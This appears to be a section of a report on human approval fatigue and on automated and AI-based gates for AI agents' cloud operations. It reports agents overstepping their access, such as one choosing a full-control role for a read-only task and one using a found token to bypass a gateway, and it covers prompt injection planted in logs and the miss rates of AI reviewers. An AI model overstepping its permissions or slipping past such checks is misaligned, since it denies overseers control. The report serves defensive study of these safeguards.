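*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked how 102 students responded to app permission requests over 15 weekdays. Each day, the students installed and ranked three apps from what they believed was an independent app store. The researchers had told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card. Every student passed a quiz on the four permissions before starting, and the instructions warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. The students saw about five permission screens a day, and 37% of the screens included a forbidden permission. Over the three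 weeks, the share of screens with a forbidden permission that they refused fell from 87% to 64%.

The result is worrying for a cloud gate because the students knew exactly what to refuse, while an approver has to work out whether a firewall rule is dangerous. The students' workload was also light, at five screens a day or about 24 a week, which is close to the 20 weekly requests in the earlier example of an agent's record.

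Habituation may not explain the whole decline. The apps were safe, so students who installed a forbidden one saw nothing bad happen and may have concluded that the warnings were empty. But the researchers had randomly assigned 47 students to a screen whose appearance changed each time and 55 to one that always looked the same. By the end, the first group still refused 76% of the forbidden apps, while the second refused 55%. Both groups had the same reasons to think the warnings were empty, so the difference probably came from the screen's appearance.

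In a second experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for half an hour on five consecutive days and rated how serious various warnings were. An eye tracker counted the points where their eyes rested on each warning, and the average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. The researchers mixed in new images every day to separate habituation from tiredness, which would have weakened responses to the new images too. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week.

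The same research group had reported similar results in two earlier studies, which are therefore not independent replications. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) found a sharp drop in activity in the brain's visual areas the second time a person saw a warning. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) found that the pattern held across a working week.

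Vance and colleagues summarise related effects that other teams found in single sessions. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often reduced the share who noticed by about two-thirds. Sunshine and colleagues (2009) found that people remembered how they had answered an earlier warning and gave the same answer to a new one, even when the risk was different. An approver who has accepted several narrow rules for `sg-database` could likewise accept the wide one.

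### How people answer coding agents

By default, Claude Code prompts users for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and says that so much clicking leads people to stop paying close attention. The company doesn't break the figure down by type of request or estimate how many of the accepted actions were wrong.

Salerno and colleagues studied how software practitioners handle such prompts. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then used the answers to write a survey, which received 115 usable responses. Of the respondents, 107 went on to the permissions questions, where they could choose more than one answer.

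| What respondents said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges | 76.6% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds cancelled out the time the agent saved. A third often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

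The problem is probably worse than the table shows. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media and relied on self-reports. They think the 33.6% who reported becoming less careful is an underestimate. Felt and colleagues found a similar gap between claims and behaviour. Most of their survey respondents claimed to have cancelled an installation because of its permissions, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could describe a time when they had.

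The 76.6% who look harder at risky requests are an encouraging sign, because most requests that reach a cloud approval gate are risky. But a deletion stands out to a programmer partly because the previous ten prompts were about reading files. If every message in an approval channel concerns a privileged operation, the approver loses that cue.

The survey also gives a hint of automation bias, as 31.8% of respondents said they oversee an agent less closely once it has performed reliably. This is reasonable up to a point, since a reliable agent needs less checking. But two interviewees relaxed after the agent had done well only several times, which is little evidence of reliability. Even after an agent makes ten correct requests in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as a quarter, at 95% confidence.

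Anthropic's usage data show people giving up approval prompts as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic cautions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier) that some of this rise may come from people changing the default setting, which asks about every action, because they want the agent to be more independent as they get to know it. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. They may therefore be watching the agent instead of approving each step. Watching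 works for code, because a programmer can restore it, but an interruption comes too late for a firewall rule that takes effect in seconds.

Switching off the prompts has done damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and counts weak user review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little, with some reports in both groups. The paper says some users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm. For cloud operations, the equivalent is a tired engineer adding a broad "allow" rule, so a company should review new allow rules as carefully as the operations they cover.

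### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue

The 93% figure sounds like proof that people have stopped reading, but careful approvers also accept nearly everything when nearly everything is harmless. If *p* is the share of requests that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong requests that the approver refuses, and *f* the share of good requests that the approver refuses, the approval rate is

$$A = 1 - pd - (1-p)f$$

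The table applies this to 1,000 requests, 20 of them wrong.

| Approver | Approval rate | Wrong requests that run |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses all the wrong ones and no others | 98.0% | 0 |
| Refuses 60% of the wrong ones and 1% of the good ones | 97.8% | 8 |
| Refuses 10% of the wrong ones and no others | 99.8% | 18 |
| Never reads and always approves | 100% | 20 |

The perfect approver has a higher approval rate than the one who lets eight wrong requests through. The approval rates for perfect review and no review differ by only two percentage points.

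An approval rate of 93% can result from very different behaviour. If 7% of requests were wrong, users who judged every request correctly would produce that rate. So would a population in which half the users approve everything and the other half refuse 14% of their requests. People also refuse harmless actions, for example because they want the agent to try another approach. A lower approval rate doesn't prove careful review either. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 requests are wrong, and that an approver approves all the good ones and refuses 60% of the wrong ones, about the rate that Yan's participants managed under per-action approval. The approval rate is 82%, but 120 wrong requests still run.

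A tool may learn from past approvals which requests it can stop asking about. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline rather than preference. If an engineer has approved 30 firewall changes without reading them, a tool that treats those approvals as a preference would remove the gate for changes the engineer was already failing to review.

### What fatigue costs

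In the earlier example, where a wrong operation cost $50,000 and a review $10, an approver who stopped 60% of wrong requests was worth asking if more than 1 request in 3,000 was wrong. If fatigue lowers *d* to 0.1, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{10}{0.1 \times 50{,}000} = \frac{1}{500}$$

If the approver's detection rate falls from 60% to 10%, the agent has to be wrong six times as often before asking the approver is worthwhile. The 10% rate is a pessimistic assumption, and nobody has measured it among cloud engineers. If the approver's rate instead fell in the same proportion as that of the students whose permission screen never changed, it would drop from 60% to 38%, and the threshold would be about 1 in 1,900.

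Fatigue can also cause a guard that asks about more operations to stop fewer mistakes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards, one that asks a person five times and one that asks about every operation. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the second guard's reviewer is clicking out of habit and misses the malicious request, while the first guard's reviewer reads every request.

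Holding fewer operations for approval can stop more mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent proposes 1,000 operations, of which 20 are wrong. If the gate holds all 1,000, a tired approver who catches 10% of the wrong ones stops two. If it holds only 100, including 15 of the wrong ones, an approver who catches 60% stops nine, even though five wrong operations never reach a person. At these detection rates, holding fewer stops more mistakes as long as the gate holds more than a sixth of the wrong operations. The actual result depends on how quickly attention falls as requests increase, which nobody seems to have measured for cloud approvals.

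An on-call engineer may tire sooner than these examples suggest, because approving is only part of the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people using an agent have to pursue their own goal while judging each action and its possible consequences, which is often more than they can keep up with. Attackers may also exploit approval fatigue.

### Measuring whether approvers are tiring

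A company can measure approval fatigue most directly with the planted requests described earlier. Vance and colleagues used the same method, mixing forbidden permissions with safe ones and tracking refusals over three weeks. A company would look for a similar decline in refusals among its own approvers, or for a difference between the first few requests of a shift and later ones.

The service should place the tests at random times. Real requests at 03:00 often come from outages and may be harder to judge than those at noon, so a lower catch rate at night wouldn't prove that the approver was tired. The service should also record how many requests the approver has answered since their last break, because 20 requests in an hour may affect attention differently from 20 in a week.

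Small companies will struggle to run enough tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 60% to 30%, a company needs about 40 planted requests early in the shift and 40 late in it. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes nearly 400 at each time. A team that handles 20 real requests a week and plants one test for every 50 would need almost four years to plant 80. It could combine its results with other teams' or run a short trial with more frequent tests.

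Decision times accumulate much faster, since every request produces one. An approver who accepts the longer port 5432 message two seconds after opening it can't have read it. However, the time between posting a chat message and receiving the click includes any delay before the approver notices the message. Timing the decision from when the approver opens a linked page excludes that delay. Times may also shorten because approvers learn where to find the important facts, just as the people in the brain scanner may have needed fewer glances at a familiar warning. If an approver's times fall sharply, the company should check that person's results on planted requests before concluding that they have stopped reading.

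### Keeping approvers attentive

Changing the message's appearance has the best experimental support. In the app-store experiment, refusals fell by 32 percentage points when the screens stayed the same, but by only 11 when they varied at random among 16 designs, half of them animated. Even with changing screens, students accepted about a quarter of the forbidden apps by the end, and the experiment lasted only three weeks. A chat message allows fewer variations, but the service could change the colour or symbol and keep the facts in the same order so that approvers can find them.

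Moving the buttons may also interrupt an automatic click. Vance and colleagues cite a 2007 laboratory experiment by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, in which people ignored warnings in risky situations less often when the option buttons appeared in random positions. On a phone at night, though, an approver who expects Deny on the left could hit Approve by mistake. A gate that moves its buttons should require confirmation after the approver presses Approve.

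The case for rotating approvers rests on the finding that attention recovers after a break. In the app-store experiment, the odds of refusing a forbidden app were about 2.2 times as high after a day or more without warnings. This estimate is imprecise (95% interval roughly 1.0 to 4.9), and the experiment didn't test rotation. A drawback of rotation is that an engineer returning after two weeks may not know that a colleague has moved the shop's application to new servers.

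Planted requests might keep people alert as well as measure their attention, since an approver who expects a bad request has a reason to look for one. A steady supply of bad requests is evidently not enough, because refusals still fell in the app store, where more than a third of the permission screens were bad. Feedback may also be needed. Students who accepted a forbidden app saw no consequence, whereas feedback may have helped the programmers in the earlier experiment catch more hidden defects. An approver who accepts a planted request should therefore learn of it immediately, with an explanation of what was wrong. The company should avoid planting requests during an outage, when an approver may mistake a real repair for a test.

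An agent could interrupt the approver less often by grouping related requests. Instead of asking five times during one repair, it could submit a plan with all five commands, and the approver could see their combined effect. People have been found to notice changes less when a dialog appears more often, which gives grouping some indirect support. But a group can hide a bad command among good ones, and an approver who wants the other four may let it through. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end, when an early error may force the agent to start again. This preference doesn't show which arrangement catches more mistakes.

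AWS recommends a second approver for higher-risk operations, and simple arithmetic shows how much this could help. If each person independently catches 60% of wrong requests and either can refuse, together they catch

$$1 - (1 - 0.6)^2 = 84\%$$

If both approvers are tired and each catches only 10% of bad requests, together they catch 19%. These figures are optimistic, because two people who read the same message tend to miss the same things, and each may rely on the other to check. The service can reduce this reliance by hiding the first decision until the second person has answered. Requiring a second approver for every request also doubles the team's reviews, which could make the fatigue worse.

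Typed confirmation slows the approver down, but its value depends on what they have to type. In Microsoft's number matching for sign-in prompts, the login screen displays a number that the person must enter in an app on their phone. Someone who receives a prompt for a login they didn't start doesn't have the number, so they can't approve it by reflex. Copying a number from an agent's approval message would be a much weaker check, because the number would appear beside every request, good or bad.

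For port 5432, the approver could type the source of the traffic instead. Typing the database's name wouldn't help because it is the same in both versions of the rule, but typing `0.0.0.0/0` would draw the approver's attention to the dangerous part of the command. This suggestion is untested, and people who type the same thing every day may start doing it automatically too.

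## What can automated policy enforcement decide without a person?

Automated policy enforcement can replace the approver wherever someone can state in advance what makes an operation wrong, using facts that a program can read. A rule that forbids opening port 5432 to the whole internet, for example, applies the same way to every request at any hour. The available facts depend on where the check runs. AWS's own permission check can't distinguish the narrow repair from one that opens the port to the whole internet.

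### Permission rules in the cloud provider

An administrator sets the first fixed rules before the agent starts work, by attaching permissions to its role. AWS also lets a company use service control policies to deny operations across many accounts at once. These policies grant no permissions, but they limit what every role in those accounts can do, so a local administrator can't override them. Such a denial suits operations that no agent should ever perform. If a company denies `ec2:DeleteVolume` to all its agents' roles, no agent can use its role to delete a storage volume, whichever tool sends the request.

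That denial needs only the name of the operation. AWS can also check some details. A sample policy from AWS lets its holder change rules only in security groups with the tag "Department: Test". A company could use the same method to let an agent repair test networks but not production ones. The agent must not have permission to edit tags, or it could tag the production group "Test" and change its rules.

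For the database, the company would want the permission to depend on the port and the source, but AWS doesn't offer this. AWS's *Can I do that with policy?* explains that a policy can test only what is in the "request context" AWS assembles for each call. For the operation that adds an inbound rule, AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EC2* lists tags, the region, the security group's identifier and its network, but not the port, protocol or source range. The agent's request contains these, as an example from AWS shows, but AWS leaves them out of the context. Organisation-wide denials have the same limit.

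A policy can look right and do nothing if it tests a value that the request context lacks. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, an equality test is false when the value is missing, so a policy that denies requests where "port equals 5432" would never apply if the context lacks the port. A negative test is more dangerous because it is true when the value is missing. A policy that allows adding any rule whose source "is not 0.0.0.0/0" would also allow 0.0.0.0/0 if the context lacks the source.

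Microsoft's Azure Policy can reject a firewall rule based on its port and source. AWS has a less selective setting, VPC Block Public Access, which blocks internet traffic to a company's networks even if its security groups allow it. The shop would need an exclusion for the part of the network that serves its website. AWS lists creating an exclusion as a separate operation, so the shop can deny it to agents. If the database is outside the excluded part, the wide rule would expose port 5432 only to machines on the private networks.

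An AWS customer who wants to refuse a security group rule because of its port or source has to put the check somewhere else. The check can run on a plan before the call, in a gateway the call passes through, or on the configuration after the change.

### Policy as code on a planned change

Terraform builds infrastructure from files. Before making changes, it computes a plan that lists what it would create, change and destroy. Policy as code means writing rules as program files and running them on that plan. Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine, evaluates rules written in a language called Rego. Raghav and colleagues class OPA as a decision mechanism, so the software that applies the plan still has to act on OPA's decision.

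Sentinel, from Terraform's maker HashiCorp, runs after Terraform plans a change and before it applies it. Its rules have three enforcement levels: advisory rules only warn, soft-mandatory rules stop the change unless an authorised person overrides them, and hard-mandatory rules stop it with no override. A soft-mandatory rule is therefore an approval gate that involves a person only after a program has found a problem.

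A plan can show effects that aren't visible in the agent's edit. Yang and colleagues asked their prototype agents to switch a virtual machine from Azure's "standard" type to "spot", which meant changing one attribute in a Terraform file. Azure can't make that change to a running machine, so Terraform destroys the machine and builds another. A rule that checked the plan would catch this, but one that searched the agent's edit for the word "delete" would miss it.

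Some values are missing from a plan because they don't exist yet. If the same plan creates `sg-application` and a security group rule that refers to it, AWS doesn't assign the group's identifier until Terraform applies the plan, so the rule's source is missing. A policy that allows missing sources could let an unsafe rule through, but one that refuses them blocks a good repair. It is safer to refuse the plan and have the engineer create the group first.

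The plan check also misses every change made outside Terraform, so the company has to give permission to edit security groups only to the program that applies checked plans. This slows urgent repairs, since even a one-line firewall change needs an edited file and a new plan.

### Rules on an agent's tool calls

A gateway receives the command with all its arguments, so a rule at the gateway can check the port and source directly. AWS sells such a check as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the gateway intercepts each request an agent makes to a tool and checks it against the customer's policies before allowing it.

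Companies write these policies in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes three parts of a policy. The effect permits or forbids a tool call. The scope specifies the caller, the tool and the gateway. The condition can test the tool's arguments. In AWS's example, a policy permits a user named John to process refunds of less than $500.

Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. When policies conflict, one matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions, a principle AWS calls "forbid wins". This is stricter than the rule order in Microsoft's agent for Azure, where an "allow" rule overrides an "ask" rule.

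AWS states that the policies apply to tool traffic routed through the gateway. They would not have stopped the agent at PocketOS, which found a token in a file and called the provider directly. A company can reduce what the rules have to check by designing narrower tools. For example, an agent can't use a tool named `connect_application_to_database` to open the database to the internet if the tool has no argument for the source.

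### Progent: new rules for each task

Company-wide rules have to be loose enough for every task. An agent repairing a database connection may need to edit `sg-database`, while an agent writing a cost report never does. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and applies a separate policy to each task. A language model writes the policy, but ordinary code enforces it by blocking any call that no rule allows.

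For the shop's outage, Progent would work roughly like this:

1. The model reads the engineer's request and the list of tools, and writes a first policy. Ideally, it allows the agent to read logs and security groups but not to change anything.
2. The agent reads the log and finds the time-outs. The model proposes a new policy that also allows a rule on port 5432 from `sg-application`.
3. A program compares the two policies. The new one allows a call that the old one didn't, so it needs approval.
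4. Suppose the log also contains an attacker's instruction to open the port to everyone, and the model adds 0.0.0.0/0 to the policy. The program detects another expansion and asks for approval again.

The comparison in steps 3 and 4 uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, Progent accepts a new policy *P′* automatically only when

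$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The solver looks for a call that the updated policy *P′* allows and the current policy *P* doesn't. If no such call exists, the update only narrows the agent's permissions. An attacker who manipulates the model can therefore make it request more permissions, but the solver will detect the expansion.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which also wrote the policies.

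| Protection on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it read anything an attacker could have changed. The person's review accounted for only the last percentage point. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. That figure would probably be higher for cloud repairs, because the researchers allowed harmless read-only tools from the start, but most repairs end with a change.

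On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. When the researchers wrote the rules by hand, no attack succeeded. But they knew which tools to trust, and a company installing a new tool may not know whether to trust it.

Newer models resist more of these attacks on their own, which leaves fewer for Progent to prevent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

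Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection and assumed that the user's request was benign. Their tests don't show how often Progent would stop an overeager agent or an honest mistake. They warn that an ambiguous task can produce a policy that allows too much. Given the request "The shop can't reach its database. Please fix it", a model could reasonably write a policy that lets the agent add any inbound rule to `sg-database`. By default Progent accepts the first policy without review, so it would then allow an overly broad rule. A company can require a person to review the first policy, which would be sensible for production networks.

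*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two other objections. First, Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and people often make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Second, a malicious tool result may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver prevents this only if someone refuses the bad expansions. In the main experiments, Progent approved them all, to imitate a careless user, and still blocked most attacks.

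The message an agent receives after a refusal also affects what it does next. Progent's default message includes the reason and an instruction to try other tools or arguments. This helps an agent that chose a bad source find a better one. But the instruction is risky when the rules only list what is forbidden, because an overeager agent may keep trying until it finds something they don't forbid.

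### Admission control in Kubernetes

Kubernetes has the same gap in its permissions as AWS, but offers a way to close it. Its permission system, role-based access control, covers which operations an identity may perform on which kinds of object. Podala Narasimha points out that it can't let an agent change the number of running copies of an application while forbidding the agent to set that number to zero, because it doesn't read the object's content.

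Admission control runs after the permission check and before Kubernetes saves the change, and it can read the whole object. Podala Narasimha's sample policy applies only to identities in the namespace (a named section of the cluster) where the agents run. It blocks changes to the system's own namespaces and the agents' namespace, deletion of applications, and scaling to zero. An agent that tries to delete an application receives a message to open a pull request instead.

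The Kubernetes server itself enforces the policy, so it still applies if an agent steals another agent's token and bypasses the gateway. An agent that found an administrator's token could get around it, because the policy checks only agent identities. The company could extend the policy to everyone, but engineers sometimes have good reason to scale an application to zero.

The sample also shows how easily a list can omit things. It covers two kinds of application object and no storage, so only an agent's permissions would stop the agent from deleting a database's volume. It blocks only scaling a service to zero copies, so an agent could still reduce a busy service from 50 copies to one.

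### Detection and repair after the change

AWS recommends finding bad security group rules after they exist. AWS Config, a service that checks an account's configuration, has ready-made rules for this. One of these, *vpc-sg-port-restriction-check*, flags security groups that open chosen ports to every IPv4 or IPv6 address. By default it checks ports 22 and 3389, which people use to log in to servers remotely, so the shop would have to add port 5432.

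AWS Config runs this rule periodically, at an interval the customer chooses from 1 to 24 hours. A port opened at a random moment would stay open for 30 minutes on average before an hourly check found it, and for 12 hours before a daily one did. A faster method is to have EventBridge, which reports each change as it happens, start a small program. AWS suggests that the program either notify the security team or restrict the group automatically.

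Automatic repair shortens the exposure, but the agent and the repair program can keep undoing each other's changes. The agent opens the port to bring the shop back, the repair program deletes the rule, the shop goes down, and the agent opens the port again. Podala Narasimha includes such loops among the threats to agent-run systems and recommends rate limits and circuit breakers, which stop an agent after a set number of actions. The repair program should also send the agent the reason for the deletion. Otherwise the agent may treat the deletion as the fault it has to fix.

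Detection has one advantage over a gateway or a plan check because it finds open ports no matter how they were opened, even if an engineer opened them by hand in the web portal.

### One rule and six changes

The following Cedar policy forbids an agent from opening two common database ports to the internet. MySQL, another database, uses port 3306, and `::/0` means every address in IPv6, the newer address system.

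```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Network__add_inbound_rule",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when {
  [3306, 5432].contains(context.input.port) &&
  ["0.0.0.0/0", "::/0"].contains(context.input.source)
};
```

Cedar refuses anything that no policy permits, so suppose that a second policy permits the agent to add and remove inbound rules. Six proposed changes then produce these verdicts:

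| Change | Verdict | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Open 5432 to 0.0.0.0/0 | Refused | Yes |
| Open 5432 to `sg-application` | Allowed | Yes |
| Open 443 to 0.0.0.0/0 on the load balancer that receives the shop's visitors | Allowed | Yes |
| Open 22 to the office's range, 203.0.113.0/24 | Allowed | Yes, but only by luck |
| Open 5432 to 10.0.0.0/8 for an application with six servers | Allowed | No |
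| Remove the only rule that lets the application reach the database | Allowed | No |

The policy allows port 22 from the office because 22 isn't on its list of ports, so it would also allow port 22 from the whole internet. Adding 22 to the list fixes this, but a company that tested the policy only on these six changes would not find the problem.

The range 10.0.0.0/8 contains about 16.8 million private addresses. In a large company, these could include every laptop and test server, so one infected laptop could try to log in to the orders database. The policy could refuse any range of more than 256 addresses, but a large application may legitimately use thousands, and a range of 256 might belong to a contractor who should have no access. The correct range depends on which machines need the database, and the command doesn't contain that information.

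The company could instead list the sources that may connect. A policy that permits port 5432 only from `sg-application` would refuse both the internet and 10.0.0.0/8. It would also refuse a new reporting program until someone updates the list. For a production database, that delay is probably worth accepting.

Removing a network access rule is hard for an automated policy to judge because it normally makes a network safer. The policy checks for access that is too wide, and this change only takes access away. The command doesn't show that the deleted rule was the last one connecting the application to its database. If the policy forbade all removals, the agent couldn't close a port that it had opened by mistake. If the shop is retiring the old application, the engineer wants the rule removed.

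The policy also relies on the tool accepting a single port number. AWS's own request takes a first and a last port, so a rule for ports 5000 to 6000 opens 5432 even though that number doesn't appear in the request. PostgreSQL can also run on other ports, such as 6432, which the policy would let an agent open to everyone.

### Computing what can reach what

The Cedar policy compares text in the request with text in a list. Reachability analysis computes whether traffic can get from one place to another, using the configuration of the whole network. For a direct connection from the internet to a database on AWS, several conditions must all hold:

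$$\text{reachable} = \text{address} \land \text{route} \land \text{subnet filter} \land \text{security group}$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". The database needs a public address, and the network needs a route to and from the internet. The security group and the filter on the database's part of the network must both let the traffic through. In the longer approval message described earlier, `reports-db` had no public address, so the wide rule exposed only `orders-db` to the internet.

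AWS researchers built a tool called Tiros that uses logic to answer such questions. It translates the network's configuration and AWS's routing behaviour into formulas, and a solver then searches for any traffic that could get through. The solver covers all IPv4 sources without trying them one by one, whereas a scan that sends real traffic tests only the connections it attempts.

AWS customers can run this kind of analysis with VPC Reachability Analyzer. The user chooses a source and a destination, and the tool reports either a path between them or the component that blocks it. The tool sends no traffic. AWS classes `CreateNetworkInsightsPath`, which sets up an analysis, as a write operation, so an approval service with strictly read-only access needs an extra permission to call it.

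Reachability analysis also finds dangers in changes that don't specify a port. Suppose `sg-database` already admits 10.0.0.0/8, and an agent connects the shop's network to a supplier's, which uses addresses in that range. The agent hasn't changed a security group, so the Cedar policy never runs. But the supplier's machines may now be able to reach the database, and comparing which machines could connect before and after the change would show this.

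The same comparison helps with the last two changes in the table. For 10.0.0.0/8, it would list the machines that gain access, perhaps 4,000 when the application uses only six. For the removed rule, it would show that the application can no longer connect. The company can turn this into a fixed check by recording which connections must always work and which must never exist. A requirement that `sg-application` can reach `orders-db` on port 5432 would block the removal. Someone still has to record that requirement and delete it when the company retires the application.

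VPC Reachability Analyzer analyzes the current configuration. To check a proposed change, the company has to apply it to a copy of the network first or use a tool that can model it. The result covers only the network, so it doesn't show whether a stolen password would work or whether an attacker could take over the public web server and use its legitimate connection to the database.

### Where fixed rules fail

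Fixed rules suit work that wears people down. A program can check thousands of requests a day without noticeably delaying a repair, and it never approves an overly broad request because the previous twenty were harmless. A rule stops every instance of the mistake it describes, while the people in Yan's experiment stopped about 60% of overreach. This comparison overstates the advantage of rules, because they miss any mistake that nobody described, whereas Yan's participants needed no list of bad actions.

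Exceptions weaken rules over time. Suppose the shop exempts one security group so that a partner can test a public demonstration database. A year later, a colleague attaches that group to a production database because the group's name looks right. The rule still runs but ignores that group, so it doesn't catch the mistake. Giving each exception an expiry date would reduce this risk, as would exempting only the demonstration database instead of the whole group.

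Rules also need updating as the infrastructure changes. A new database product may use a different port, and a new provider may describe firewall rules in a different format. If nobody is responsible for the rules, engineers will probably notice the ones that block their work, but not the ones that allow too much until something goes wrong.

The software that enforces a rule can fail as well. On 4 October 2021, a command meant to measure spare capacity on Facebook's backbone, the network that links its data centres, shut down every backbone connection. According to Facebook (2021), a tool audited commands like this to prevent such mistakes, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

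A second fixed rule made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate the site's name into addresses, stop announcing themselves to the internet when they can't reach the data centres. This is sensible when one location has a fault, but with the whole backbone down, every location applied the rule at once. Nobody could find Facebook's servers, even though the DNS servers were still running. The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools engineers needed for the repair. The engineers had to go to the data centres in person, where strict physical security slowed them further. Facebook considers that security worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

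No AI agent was involved. A Facebook spokesman told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the company had nothing to add about the audit tool, so outsiders can't tell whether ordinary testing would have found the bug. Facebook also doesn't say whether a person reviewed the command. An approver might well have let it through, since the command was only meant to measure capacity.

A company can look for such bugs with the same isolated tests it runs on the approval gate. It can also use different software for the checks before and after a change. If a bug in the gateway lets through a change that opens port 5432, AWS Config may still detect the open port because it doesn't run the faulty code.

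Even a bug-free policy rule can't determine whether an engineer wanted to retire an application or repair it. Only the engineer's request shows that, and a fixed rule can't interpret ordinary language.

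## Can another AI model do the approving?

A second AI model can judge whether the agent's proposed action may run. Unlike a fixed rule, this model reviewer can read the engineer's request, and it answers within seconds at any hour. In Anthropic's tests on coding work, its model reviewer stopped many more dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts. But it sometimes takes a vague request as permission for something dangerous, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

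Anthropic's reviewer is the best documented. It is part of auto mode, a Claude Code setting. Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026 as a remedy for approval fatigue, since users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default.

An AI reviewer can catch an agent choosing more access than its task requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The reviewer noticed that the role didn't match the request and blocked it.

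### How auto mode decides

In outline, an action goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules settle what they can. Claude Code allows tools that only read, and most edits to files inside the project. Users can add rules that allow an action, forbid it or require a person's answer.
2. A fast filter judges everything else, including shell commands. The model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs.
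3. If the filter flags the action, the model judges it again and this time reasons before answering.
4. If the model still refuses, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and a person decides.

The limit in the last step matters because the reviewer could make a mistake on each new attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that tried three versions of a dangerous command would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a reviewer that refuses one wide firewall rule will probably refuse a similar one.

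When an alarm starts an agent at night, the agent may have nobody to ask for approval. In that case, the refused action doesn't run and the agent carries on working, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic reports two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through:

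$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{harmless actions blocked}}{\text{all harmless actions}} \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{\text{dangerous actions allowed}}{\text{all dangerous actions}}$$

The company measured them on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Filter and second judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
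| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second judgement clears about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter caught. A company that cares more about missed dangers than about interruptions could instead send everything the filter flags to a person.

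The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. For the 1,000 synthetic thefts, it runs only from about 4% to 7%. The 52 actions are ones that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing, and the reviewer may do worse on those. Anthropic also used the 52 actions to tune the fast filter, so the filter would probably do worse than 6.6% on new actions.

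When few actions are dangerous, most of a reviewer's refusals can be mistakes even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the reviewer would block 83 of them and about 400 harmless ones, so five out of six refusals would be mistakes. In auto mode, most of these mistakes make the agent try again rather than take up a person's time.

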